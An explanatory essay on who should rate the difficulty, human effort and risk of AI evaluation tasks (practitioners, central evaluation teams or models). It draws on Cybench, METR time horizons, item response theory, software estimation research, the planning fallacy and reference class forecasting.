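# Who should judge how hard an AI evaluation task is: practitioners, central evaluators or models

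## What is being rated, by whom, and how a rating can be checked

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that researchers give an AI model to find out what it can do. The result is usually a score, the share of tasks the model completed, which means little to anyone who does not know the tasks. Evaluators therefore rate the tasks by how hard they are, how long they would take a person, and how much danger a model's success would indicate. These ratings can come from people who do such work for a living, the team that runs the evaluation, or AI models. The choice of rater matters because many AI developers have committed to using the results of such evaluations to decide on safeguards.

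### One task and the three ratings it needs

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 cybersecurity puzzles from four hacking competitions. In one of them, Unbreakable, the contestant faces a Python program that screens whatever a user types for forbidden input before executing it. The contestant must get a command past the screen and read out a secret string, the "flag". A model passes if it submits the right flag and fails otherwise.

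A *difficulty label* is a category or number that rates how hard a task is. Cybench uses first solve time, which is how long the fastest team in the original competition took to solve the task. This was 123 minutes for Unbreakable and ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes across the benchmark. Other benchmarks use categories. Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a model carries out tasks by typing commands in a terminal, labels 30 of its 89 tasks as hard. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound* (2026) took all its test tasks from those 30.

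Difficulty labels help people interpret scores. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that models running without hints solved no task with a first solve time above 11 minutes, which is much more informative than a percentage. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, also splits its Cybench results by difficulty, though it warns that labels based on human speed do not always match how well models perform.

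An *effort estimate* is a judgement, made without timing anyone, of how long a task would take a specified kind of person. The 123 minutes cannot be used as an effort estimate because it is the time of the quickest team in a contest. A competent specialist working alone would probably need longer, and someone has to judge how much longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a cyber expert would take to complete each task in one of its cybersecurity suites.

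The main use of effort estimates is to compute a *time horizon*, the human task length at which a statistical fit predicts that a model will succeed half the time. If the estimates are too short, the horizon will be too. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, used first solve times to anchor the estimates for other hacking tasks, and agreed with a reader that this might help explain why the horizons were so much shorter than those for software engineering.

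A *risk rating* is a judgement of how much more likely harm becomes if a model can do a task. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity specialists to rate the task Unbreakable. They asked the specialists to imagine a criminal group using a model that could solve Unbreakable but no harder task, and to estimate the group's chance of creating malware. The researchers told them the chance was 25% without a model. After discussion, the five specialists who rated this task gave estimates between 30% and 45%.

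Risk ratings determine when developers add safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes current practice as a set of if-then rules, in which an evaluation showing a dangerous capability at a certain level triggers a certain set of protections. Someone has to decide which tasks mark that level, and that decision is a risk rating even if nobody writes down a probability.

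A task can rank high on one of the three ratings and lower on another. One specialist in the malware workshop gave Unbreakable 40%, but had given 45% to a task with a first solve time of only 42 minutes, because the specialist considered Unbreakable more tedious than creative. The longer task was therefore rated as the weaker sign of danger. Difficulty labels and effort estimates, however, are often hard to tell apart. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a benchmark of software problems with a visual component, defines difficulty as the time an experienced developer would need, so its difficulty labels are effort estimates. Three annotators each chose one of four labels for every task in a sample of 100, and the majority choice became the task's label.

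### Who does the rating

A *practitioner* is a task's author, a maintainer of the code involved, or a specialist who does such tasks for a living. A *central evaluator* is a member of the team that runs the whole evaluation, and rates tasks from many fields on one scale. The third possible rater is an AI model that reads the task and returns a rating.

Few evaluations rely on only one kind of rater, and they differ in who makes the first estimate and who can overrule it. METR, the research organisation behind the best-known time horizons, needs a human completion time for every task in its suite. Where it has no measurement, a researcher acts as central evaluator and estimates the time, "potentially consulting an expert", according to its March review of its own method (METR 2026). The malware workshop used all three kinds of rater. Specialists gave the probabilities, but they worked from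 task descriptions that the research team had produced with the help of a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that one of Cybench's creators had checked. In the later cybersecurity study by Murray and colleagues, nine specialists estimated one attack scenario, and language models playing experts produced estimates at scale. One human specialist then checked the models' figures for implausible ones.

### Human time as a yardstick

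To show that one rater is more accurate than another, an evaluator needs a standard to compare their ratings with. There are two candidates, and *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guideline for task writers, uses both. It starts from what is hard for a human expert, then calls trials with models "the best diagnostic we have".

Human time is measured through *baselines*, which are timed attempts at an evaluation task by qualified people, called baseliners. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon measurements, used more than 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents.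 METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners.

These people were *low-context*, meaning they knew the field but weren't already familiar with the project a task came from. *High-context* people are, and this can make them much faster. On a few of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

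When several people complete the same task, METR combines their times using the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR uses the geometric mean because the times are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. A person who takes three times as long as is typical is about as common as one who takes a third as long, so slow times would dominate an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts models' performance better. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

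METR leaves failed attempts out of its time estimates, which is a more awkward problem. If two baseliners finish a task in 2 and 3 hours and a third gives up after 8, METR rates the task at about two and a half hours and ignores the third attempt. Failures are common on the longer tasks, where only 286 of 558 baselines succeeded.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for counting only successful attempts. Estimating how the chance of success rises with time spent would take far more baselines per task than anyone could collect. And many people failed for reasons that have no bearing on models. Some lacked the expertise, some seem to have got bored, and the pay scheme rewarded contractors for guessing quickly or giving up so that they could move on to better-paying tasks. Kwa and colleagues concede that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where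 often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. METR's January note mentions an alternative, survival analysis, which would raise measured times by counting the third person's attempt as evidence that the task takes more than 8 hours.

For the tasks in RE-Bench, a machine learning suite, the "human time" is a fixed time limit rather than a completion time. Baseliners had 8 hours to do as well as they could. METR records each task as 8 hours long, and to pass, a model must reach the average score that people reached in about that time.

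Once every task has a length, METR fits a curve to each model's record of passes and failures:

P(success) = σ( s × (log h − log t) )

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and s is a slope that sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. The fit finds the h and s that best match the record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the model has an even chance of success on a task of length h. For a model with a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an 8-hour one.

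### Difficulty inferred from the models themselves

The other yardstick leaves people out. *Empirical difficulty* is difficulty inferred from which models succeed and fail at a task. The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring human tests. Its simplest version, as Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, apply it to AI agents, has one parameter per task:

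P(success) = σ(θ − β)

θ (theta) is the ability of the agent, meaning a model together with the software that lets it act. β (beta) is the difficulty of the task, and σ is the same logistic function as before. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of success is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%; one unit lower, 27%. Nobody supplies the difficulties in advance. The fit works out every θ and every β together from a large table of passes and failures, and a task that only the strongest agents solve ends up with a high β. Krsteski and Meyer's main analysis covers 5,230 tasks and 497 agents. Since only the difference between θ and β matters, the scale has no natural zero, and they fix it by setting the average ability to zero.

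METR's curve closely resembles this one but uses the logarithm of human time in place of β. The result is therefore in hours, and one model's result does not depend on which other models were in the table.

Empirical difficulty also has a weakness, because β reflects anything that affects whether agents fail. A task looks very hard if a faulty environment makes it impossible, and easy if models already know it from their training data. Krsteski and Meyer list feasibility, strictness of scoring and familiarity among the things that can influence β. The two measures can also disagree about a sound task. AISI observes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard, so a rater can be accurate by one measure and inaccurate by the other.

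### Being wrong in different ways

Take four tasks with baselines, and two raters who have not seen the times.

| Task | Measured time | Rater A | A ÷ measured | Rater B | B ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 min | 15 min | 0.5 | 1 h | 2 |
| 2 | 1 h | 30 min | 0.5 | 30 min | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 h | 2 h | 0.5 | 8 h | 2 |
| 4 | 20 h | 10 h | 0.5 | 10 h | 0.5 |

The columns of ratios are the natural way to express the error, because a 30-minute error is serious for the first task and trivial for the fourth, while an error of a factor of two means much the same at any task length. METR also treats an error in task length as a factor that multiplies the true time, and it judges that 80% of its own estimates are within a factor of four of the true time.

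Rater A's estimates are all half the measured time. This is *bias*, error in a consistent direction. Rater B's estimates are sometimes double the measured time and sometimes half. Rater B has no overall bias, because these errors cancel, but has *noise*, error that varies from one judgement to the next.

Rank correlation uses only the order of the ratings, not their sizes. The common version, Spearman's, is 1 when a rater puts the tasks in exactly the right order, around 0 when the order is unrelated to the truth, and −1 when it is reversed. Rater A scores 1, and rater B, who swapped the first two tasks, scores 0.8. Krsteski and Meyer report this alongside pairwise accuracy, the share of task pairs that a rater puts in the right order. Here, A gets six out of six pairs right and B gets five. Such measures are the obvious choice for empirical difficulty because β is not in minutes.

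Ratings with a perfect rank correlation can still produce seriously wrong time horizons. In METR's formula only the ratio of h to t matters, so replacing the measured figures with A's would exactly halve every model's horizon. A model with a 50% success rate on 4-hour tasks would be recorded as having a 2-hour horizon. An evaluator who only wants to sort tasks into easy and hard could use A's ratings unchanged.

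### Why anyone has to judge at all

Even if timed attempts are the better evidence, it is hard to get them for every task. Baselines are expensive, especially long ones, and some tasks had no baseline because nobody agreed to try them or nobody who tried succeeded. METR came fairly close to timing every task in its first suite, where 148 of 169 tasks had baselines and researchers estimated the other 21.

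As models improved, METR needed longer tasks, and in January 2026 it released an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 had measured human times, one fewer than before, and the rest had estimates. Measured times are therefore scarcest for the longest tasks, which is where the strongest models' horizons now fall. In its January note, METR reports a colleague's concern that if the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much AI progress sped up in 2025. METR now states on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present suite.

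Measurements of empirical difficulty are limited in a similar way. Krsteski and Meyer calculate that getting ten results per task on a benchmark of 100 tasks takes 1,000 full runs and around 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read). A task that every model fails also gets no useful β, because the data show that it is harder than anything the models can do but not by how much.

Running a model on Unbreakable shows whether it finds the flag, and timing people shows how long they need. Neither result can show whether the risk ratings are right, because the specialists' 30% to 45% is an estimate of what a criminal group would achieve with that model.

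## The case for the people who do the work

When nobody has timed a task, the obvious choice is to ask someone who does that kind of work, because a task description leaves a lot out. Given the task "Recover the records from this damaged database", someone who has done it before may know that the usual recovery tool crashes on large files and that checking the recovered records takes longer than recovering them. They may also remember how long the last such job took, whereas a rater without that experience has to guess.

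Software companies usually rely on practitioners' judgment to price work they haven't started. Jørgensen (2004), in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, collected surveys of how companies make these estimates. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 83% of estimators mainly compared the new job informally with old ones, and only 7% used formal models. Jørgensen found no study in which most estimates came from a formal model.

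### Experts against formulas

Jørgensen counts an estimate as expert estimation if it comes from someone with recognised expertise in the task and relies a good deal on intuition that nobody could reconstruct afterwards. The alternative in his review is a formula, which usually calculates effort from the size of the planned program.

Fifteen studies compared experts' estimates with those from formulas. By Jørgensen's count, five favoured the experts, five favoured the formulas and five found no difference. He noticed that the experts did better in all four experiments where the formulas had not been adjusted to the organisation whose projects were being estimated. In another four experiments, the formulas had been adjusted and did as well as the people or better, but the people had little chance to use what they knew. Three of those experiments tested students, and the fourth tested professionals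 working from project information in an unfamiliar format. Practitioners seem to do best when they know something important that the formula leaves out.

Jørgensen gives the example that an experienced project leader knows which programmers polish their work well beyond what the customer asked for, and hardly any formula takes this into account. He thinks knowledge like this is one reason software experts compare better with formulas than clinicians do. A 1957 summary of about 20 studies of clinical judgement found that statistical models did at least as well as the clinicians in every one. The other reason he gives is that the formulas for software are worse than those in most other fields.

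The four studies in which experts did better are also small. One had 14 project leaders estimate a single finished project. Another had five professionals estimate ten projects, and those five included both the most and the least accurate estimator in the comparison. A third tested one expert on five projects, and the last covered only one project. There is more data from real work, but the results are mixed. Experts' estimates were more accurate than the formula's on 145 maintenance tasks in one organisation, but a model that looked up similar past tasks beat the experts on 140 changes to another system.

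All fifteen studies compare expert judgement with formal methods. None compares practitioners with people who know less about the work, such as an evaluation team rating tasks from many fields, and that is a bigger gap in the evidence for someone choosing a rater for AI evaluations.

### Being good at a task and being good at estimating it

Jørgensen also surveyed 18 experienced project leaders about how they choose estimators. All of them looked for experience in the field, but only four considered how accurate a person's past estimates had been. He took their assumption to be that "the people most competent in solving the task should estimate it", which he thinks is sometimes true but needs several qualifications.

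Jørgensen and a colleague studied 54 software maintainers. Those who knew the application well ran into fewer problems but were no better at predicting their own work. A simple statistical formula predicted the problems better than maintainers with long experience did. Jørgensen therefore recommends keeping separate records of how well each person does the work, how well they estimate it, and how well they judge the uncertainty of their estimates. Someone who is excellent at listing the steps of a job may be the wrong person to estimate how many hours they will take. *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation* argues that the step from understanding a problem to giving a numerical estimate is particularly poorly understood.

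He also noticed that expertise improved predictions in the studies where experts were uninvolved observers, but not in those where people predicted their own performance. He concludes that experience may improve estimates a great deal only if the estimator is not involved.

This is good news for evaluators, because a specialist who rates a task usually won't have to do it. It is less reassuring about task authors, who may want their tasks to count as hard. Jørgensen warns that people with a strong interest in the outcome cannot be expected to give realistic estimates, even if they have the longest and most relevant experience.

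### Optimism about one's own work

The best-known objection to asking the people who do the work is the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to believe that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested it in five studies with university students.

In the first study, 37 students close to finishing an honours thesis predicted when they would submit it. Those who finished during the study had predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Only 30% of all the students met their best estimate. The students also predicted a date assuming that "everything went as poorly as it possibly could", and fewer than half had finished by then.

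Another of the studies suggests why. Students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans for it, and only 1% were about past problems. Yet most could recall finishing late before. They tended to blame temporary or unusual causes, more so than when they explained a friend's lateness.

The last two studies used a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. Some students only predicted when they would finish. Others first recalled how they had done on similar assignments. A third group also worked out what finish date their past record implied and described how they might end up finishing then. The researchers also recruited observers, gave each one a student's own prediction along with that student's plans, past record or both, and asked them to predict when the student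 would finish.

| Who made the prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | −1.3 | 1.8 |
| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Students who also applied them to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| Observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | +1.7 | 2.7 |

Early and late predictions cancel out in the fourth column but not in the fifth. Remembering past assignments alone made little difference. Applying those memories to the current task removed the bias, but the typical prediction was still off by about two days. Observers, who weren't doing the task themselves, were too pessimistic by slightly more than the students were too optimistic, and their predictions were no more accurate.

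It is unclear how much of this carries over to effort estimates. Buehler and colleagues measured the days until a task was done, not the hours spent on it. The tutorial took about an hour of work, and students finished it almost a week later. They probably misjudged when they would get round to it, and an effort estimate leaves out that delay.

Experiments on working time are more favourable to people with experience. In *Exploring the time prediction process*, participants predicted how long they would take to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. They consistently overestimated the time for the simple three-disk version, and those who had practised beforehand made more accurate predictions. In professional software work, however, Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* found that 60–80% of projects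 exceeded their planned effort or schedule, with average overruns of about 30–40%. Expert judgement is the most common estimation method in that field.

### Experts predicting how long others will take

Asking specialists about somebody else's work avoids the optimism they may have about their own, but it is prone to another bias, which psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*: people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it.

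*The Curse of Expertise* (Hinds, 1999) tested whether this distorts time estimates. In one study, experts, people with moderate experience and novices predicted how long novices would take to complete a complex task. In the other, Hinds created the differences in expertise in a laboratory, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the sort of people who become experts. In both studies, people with more expertise made worse predictions. They underestimated the novices' times, and techniques intended to correct this did little to help. Hinds suggested that people with moderate experience might be the best judges of how novices will do.

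The effect appears in predictions of other people's knowledge as well as predictions of time. In the four experiments of *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, participants studied trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know the answers. Their own knowledge consistently affected their estimates.

Hinds's result is a serious problem for anyone who wants experts to predict how long beginners will take, but evaluators usually want an easier prediction. METR's baseliners were experienced professionals, so an outside specialist who estimates their times is thinking about people much like themselves, and Hinds's experiments probably overstate the error. A maintainer or task author is in a worse position, because the baseliner lacks their knowledge of the project. METR's maintainers were much faster than its contractors, so a maintainer who answers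 with their own time could greatly underestimate the baseliner's.

### Getting the order right and getting the level right

Teachers ought to be good at this kind of judgement, because they know the people who will take the test and see results all the time. Südkamp and colleagues (2012) combined 75 studies that compared teachers' judgements of their students with the students' results on achievement tests. The average correlation was 0.63 and the median 0.53, according to Kaufmann (2024) in *Teachers' judgment accuracy*. *Absolute and Relative Judgment Accuracy* notes that the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.84, so in at least one case the judgements had almost no relationship to the results. Kaufmann analysed 122 studies covering almost 86,000 students and found an average correlation of 0.58, or 0.65 after correcting for unreliable tests and judgements.

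Experience in the job may help. In *Where experience makes a difference*, experienced teachers scored higher than novices at judging all five types of student. The gap was widest for students who overestimate themselves, with average scores of 0.58 and 0.29. Südkamp and colleagues also found that teachers were more accurate when they knew what test their judgements would be compared with, and when they made specific judgements instead of general ones. By analogy, a practitioner who rates an evaluation task should probably see exactly how it is scored.

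These correlations are limited as evidence about rating tasks because they measure how well teachers ranked students, not how accurately they judged the students' level, and because the teachers were rating students rather than questions. *Teachers’ monitoring of students’ text comprehension* points out that the studies used a single judgement per student, or an average of several, and so cannot show whether teachers know which material a student has learned well and which less well.

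*Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty* (Impara and Plake, 1998) tested whether raters can make the estimates required by the Angoff method, a common way to set pass marks. Experts using this method picture candidates who are just competent enough to pass and estimate how they would do on each question, as *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* explains. The estimates add up to the pass mark. Impara and Plake had 26 sixth-grade teachers estimate how their students would do on a 50-question science test, which 724 students took. The teachers were more accurate about the whole group than about borderline students, but not very accurate about either. Even raters who know the test-takers can struggle to estimate how a particular kind of person will do.

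A common response is that experts should only rank questions by difficulty. Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining*, cites earlier research in which judges were good at predicting which questions were harder than others, but not how hard they were. He then tested experts' comparisons of question difficulty on six school mathematics exams, each taken by more than 5,000 pupils. The correlation between the experts' judgements and the pupils' results was between 0.26 and 0.57 in absolute value. In most cases, the judgements were about as informative as the answers of one randomly chosen pupil, and the answers of five pupils were almost certain to be more informative.

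Benton also warns that a wide range of difficulty can inflate a correlation. If the exams had included some sums with single-digit numbers, the judges would have correctly called them easy, and the correlation would have gone up without the judges getting any better at telling the other questions apart. Similarly, if an AI evaluation includes both two-minute and twenty-hour tasks, a rater can get a good correlation across the whole suite and still be poor at ordering the long tasks.

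Judgements of level can also be wrong in either direction. In *Relationships between Bloom’s taxonomy, judges’ estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties*, a panel of experts labelled the questions in a medical exam easy, medium or difficult. On average, the questions they called difficult were harder than those they called medium, which were harder than those they called easy. But the label matched the measured difficulty for only 54% of questions. Another 34% were easier than the panel expected, and 11% were harder. Hinds's experts, by contrast, underestimated difficulty. An evaluator therefore can't assume that experts' figures are too low and raise them all.

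### What might make practitioners' estimates better

Defenders of practitioners can accept much of this but blame how people ask practitioners for their judgements. One suggestion is to give practitioners records of past jobs so that they don't have to rely on memory. In a survey of 112 software organisations, cost overruns were more common where estimators relied on personal memory, though these organisations may also differ in other ways. Direct tests give mixed results. In a study of 14 student projects, estimates were no more accurate for projects with access to a database of past experience.

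The most promising result Jørgensen reports comes from an experiment in which 25 students estimated 19 projects. Estimates were most accurate when a person picked the most similar past project and a simple formula adjusted for the difference in size. People were good at finding the comparison but bad at the adjustment. This fits the argument for practitioners fairly well, since they are supposed to be good at recognising similar jobs. But the students had little relevant experience, so it is not yet known how much better specialists would do. Reference class forecasting extends the use of records by starting from how long a whole group of similar jobs took.

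Records can also correct overconfidence. In several industrial software projects, the actual effort fell between the estimators' minimum and maximum for fewer than half of the activities. InfoQ's *Software development effort estimation* recommends setting the range from the size of past errors instead of asking people for it. Jørgensen and a colleague tested a related method on maintenance tasks. The estimator gives a most likely figure, calculates the limits as fixed proportions of it, such as half and double, and then judges how likely the actual effort is to fall between them. This significantly improved the match between how confident estimators were and how often they were right.

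The evidence that breaking a task into parts brings out hidden steps is surprisingly weak. Doing so improved accuracy in only one of two experiments on software tasks. In another study, the estimator who compared whole projects was more accurate than those who split them up. In a third, software professionals who added up the parts were more optimistic than those who started from the whole. Jørgensen explains that people easily forget activities and allow too little for unexpected events, which weakens the claim that practitioners can be trusted to see the hidden steps. He recommends making two independent estimates, one from the parts and one from the whole.

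A checklist might help them remember. In one medical study, general radiologists with a checklist read mammograms as well as specialists did. Jørgensen found no study that measured how checklists affect software estimates, although many companies told him that checklists were among their most useful tools. He asked 13 software professionals to list reasons why their estimates might be wrong. Nine then raised their estimates and four lowered them, for an average increase of 10%. Nobody built the software, so we can't tell whether the new estimates were better.

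The other suggestion is to ask about a specific kind of worker, for example "a security engineer with five years' experience who has never seen this code", instead of asking "how long would this take you?" According to a blog at Colby College, Buehler and others found in 2012 that people who pictured someone else doing a task thought of more possible setbacks. Jørgensen mentions unpublished data on sixty software tasks in which people were slightly less optimistic about others' work than about their own. The 1994 observers became too pessimistic, Hinds's experts underestimated how long novices would take, and Impara and Plake's teachers made less accurate estimates for borderline students than for the whole group. None of these studies asked specialists to estimate how long an equally skilled person new to the project would take, which is what METR's baselines measure.

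## The case for a central team

Practitioners in different fields may mean different things by the same difficulty label. A security specialist might call a six-hour puzzle medium because some puzzles take days, while a web developer calls a six-hour bug hard because most take an hour. A central evaluator who rates both can put them on one scale, which is necessary for any time horizon that mixes fields. The central team has also seen the results of many earlier tasks, and it usually gains nothing if a particular task looks hard or easy.

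A central team will know less than a specialist about most of the tasks it rates. Defenders of central rating reply that knowing a job in detail often misleads people about how long it will take.

### The outside view

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a group of academics and teachers on a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. When everyone wrote down how long the project would take, the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the group's expert in curriculum development to think of similar teams at the same stage. He said about 40% had never finished, and he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

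The answers on the slips of paper came from the *inside view*, in which people imagine the steps of their own project and what might go wrong. The *outside view* ignores those details and asks how similar projects turned out. Kahneman concedes in McKinsey Quarterly that the expert's survey of other teams was informal. The story also complicates the case for taking estimates away from practitioners, because the expert was the only person who knew how the other teams had done, though he didn't use that knowledge until someone asked. A central team can ask about similar projects every time, and can answer from written records instead of memory.

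*Reference class forecasting* is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster first chooses a class of similar past projects, which must be large enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough for the projects to be comparable. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, consider 20 to 30 projects enough to begin with. The forecaster then works out how far each project's final cost exceeded its estimate, which gives a distribution of overruns. Finally, the forecaster decides where the new project belongs in that distribution and adjusts its estimate accordingly.

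The UK Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004, using figures that Flyvbjerg had helped to produce. The figures for roads came from 172 finished projects. In 80% of them the overrun was no more than 32%, so planners who want an 80% chance of staying within budget add 32% to their estimate. Planners who accept an even chance add 15%. For rail projects, which overrun by more, the additions are 57% and 40%.

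The first project to get this treatment was Edinburgh's Tram Line 2. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingencies and optimism, making about £320 million in all. The consultants Ove Arup, who reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail figures to the base cost instead:

£255 million × 1.40 = £357 million, for a 50% chance of staying within budget

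£255 million × 1.57 = £400 million, for an 80% chance

The Edinburgh tram project's own risk analysis, which relied on expert judgement, concluded that an extra 15% would give a 90% chance of staying within budget. Flyvbjerg's data on past rail projects implied that an extra 68% was needed. Ove Arup could draw on those data without working out what might go wrong under Edinburgh's streets. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the project's eventual overrun at 52% in real terms. This supports the larger correction only loosely, because the 2004 forecast covered Line 2 and the overrun is for the project as a whole.

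Flyvbjerg is the method's main advocate, so tests by other people are stronger evidence. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared it with the most common traditional forecasting methods on data from real projects, and it performed best at forecasting both cost and time.

An evaluation team could do the same with its tasks. It would collect tasks that have both an effort estimate and a measured baseline time, and divide each baseline time by the estimate. If the median ratio were 1.5, the team would raise a new estimate of 6 hours to 9. A cautious road builder would use a ratio above the median to avoid running out of money, but the evaluation team should use the median, because deliberately overestimating task lengths would overstate every model's time horizon.

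Finding a suitable reference class is harder, because METR has only five baselines for its longest tasks and Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend 20 to 30 cases. The team could borrow ratios from shorter tasks, but it would have to assume that long tasks overrun in the same proportion. Flyvbjerg and Budzier also warn that people can bring the optimism back in the final step if they decide, without objective evidence, that their own project is safer than the rest of the class.

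### Independent estimates of what weapons will cost

US weapons programmes are the closest test of central estimation in a large institution. Before development begins, the military service that wants the weapon estimates its cost, and a separate office makes an *independent cost estimate*. According to GAO's *Pulling the Point Estimate Together and Comparing to an Independent Cost Estimate*, the second office is usually higher in the decision-making process and outside the programme's chain of command. The offices are separate because programmes compete for money, and a low estimate helps them get it.

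In 2008, GAO, the US government's audit office, published both development cost estimates for 20 major programmes, along with an updated estimate from December 2007. Five of the programmes show how much the results varied.

| Programme | Service's estimate ($ million) | Independent estimate ($ million) | Updated estimate, December 2007 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk | 905 | 992 | 3,515 |
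| Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle | 1,056 | 1,438 | 3,556 |
| Future Combat Systems | 20,248 | 27,184 | 27,955 |
| Multi-mission Maritime Aircraft | 6,100 | 6,970 | 6,804 |
| Wideband Global SATCOM | 296 | 414 | 323 |

The independent estimate was higher than the service's in 19 of the 20 programmes and nearer to the updated figure in 16. The median expected overrun was 13% against the services' estimates and 3% against the independent ones. Many programmes were unfinished, so the updated figures are forecasts of total development cost. The independent office also made some very large errors, with the updated figure at least 50% above its estimate in six programmes.

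Much of the independent estimators' advantage seems to come from giving higher figures. Adding 10% to every service estimate would also have brought it closer to the updated figure in 16 of the 20 programmes, and the independent estimates were more accurate than that crude correction in only nine. The 10% was chosen with hindsight, and it would have been far too small for Future Combat Systems, where the independent estimate was 34% higher than the service's and within 3% of the updated figure. But for a typical programme, a standard correction for optimism would have done about as well as a second team of estimators.

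McNicol, Tyson and colleagues (2005), in *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems*, studied the cost of buying the weapons rather than developing them. They had usable data for 25 programmes and generally counted an estimate as acceptable if it was within 25% of the actual cost. In 17 programmes, the independent estimate and the military service's own estimate were within 10% of each other, and the researchers judged both acceptable in 14. In the other eight, the independent estimate was more than 10% higher. The researchers judged the independent estimate acceptable in four of these and the service's estimate acceptable in only one.

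Those four successes are weaker evidence for the independent office than they appear, because the researchers lacked the cost data to score them by their usual rule and relied on judgement. In the four programmes they could score from figures, each side was closer in two. They call their results "indicative, not definitive".

They also report that average growth in procurement costs fell from 30% to 16% after the Defense Department introduced independent estimates in 1972, though they note that the review process that came with the estimates may have caused the drop. Norway has required outside checks on large public projects since 2000, and SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, found that 80% of them stayed within the budget parliament had approved. Such figures are hard to interpret because a more generous budget is easier to meet, and people may spend the extra money because it is there.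 Task ratings avoid this problem as long as baseliners don't see the estimate.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) provides more direct evidence about incentives. Rail projects usually compete for grants from a limited national budget, while road projects tend to be funded by block grants and don't compete with each other directly. On average, rail cost overruns are about twice as large as those for roads. In a study of traffic forecasts for 234 projects, deliberate slanting was a stated main cause of error in 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Incentives may not explain the whole gap, since planners also get more practice with roads.

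People who write AI tasks may face the opposite pressure, because they may want their tasks to look hard. A central team avoids this only if it has no stake of its own. Evaluators employed by an AI company may care how the company's model scores across the whole suite, which is one reason for outside review of developers' risk reports. A benchmark's creators may also want the whole benchmark to look difficult.

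### What agreement under a rubric shows

A central team can write down its standard so that others can apply it. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can turn an English description into TLA+, a language for specifying a computer system's behaviour in a form that a program can check. They labelled 1,300 specifications as basic, intermediate or advanced, using a rubric based on the features each one contains. For example, a specification with one process and simple data is basic, and one that requires something to happen eventually is advanced.

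Two annotators then relabelled 50 specifications under the same rubric. Their labels had a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.8. Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. Suppose two raters agree on 44 of 50 items, or 88%, and would have agreed on 20, or 40%, by chance. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.8. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

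The correction for chance matters most when one label is very common. In another check, pairs of annotators judged whether the benchmark's English descriptions were faithful to the specifications. They agreed on 94% of 400 descriptions, but kappa was 0.84 because most descriptions were faithful, so the annotators would often have agreed by chance.

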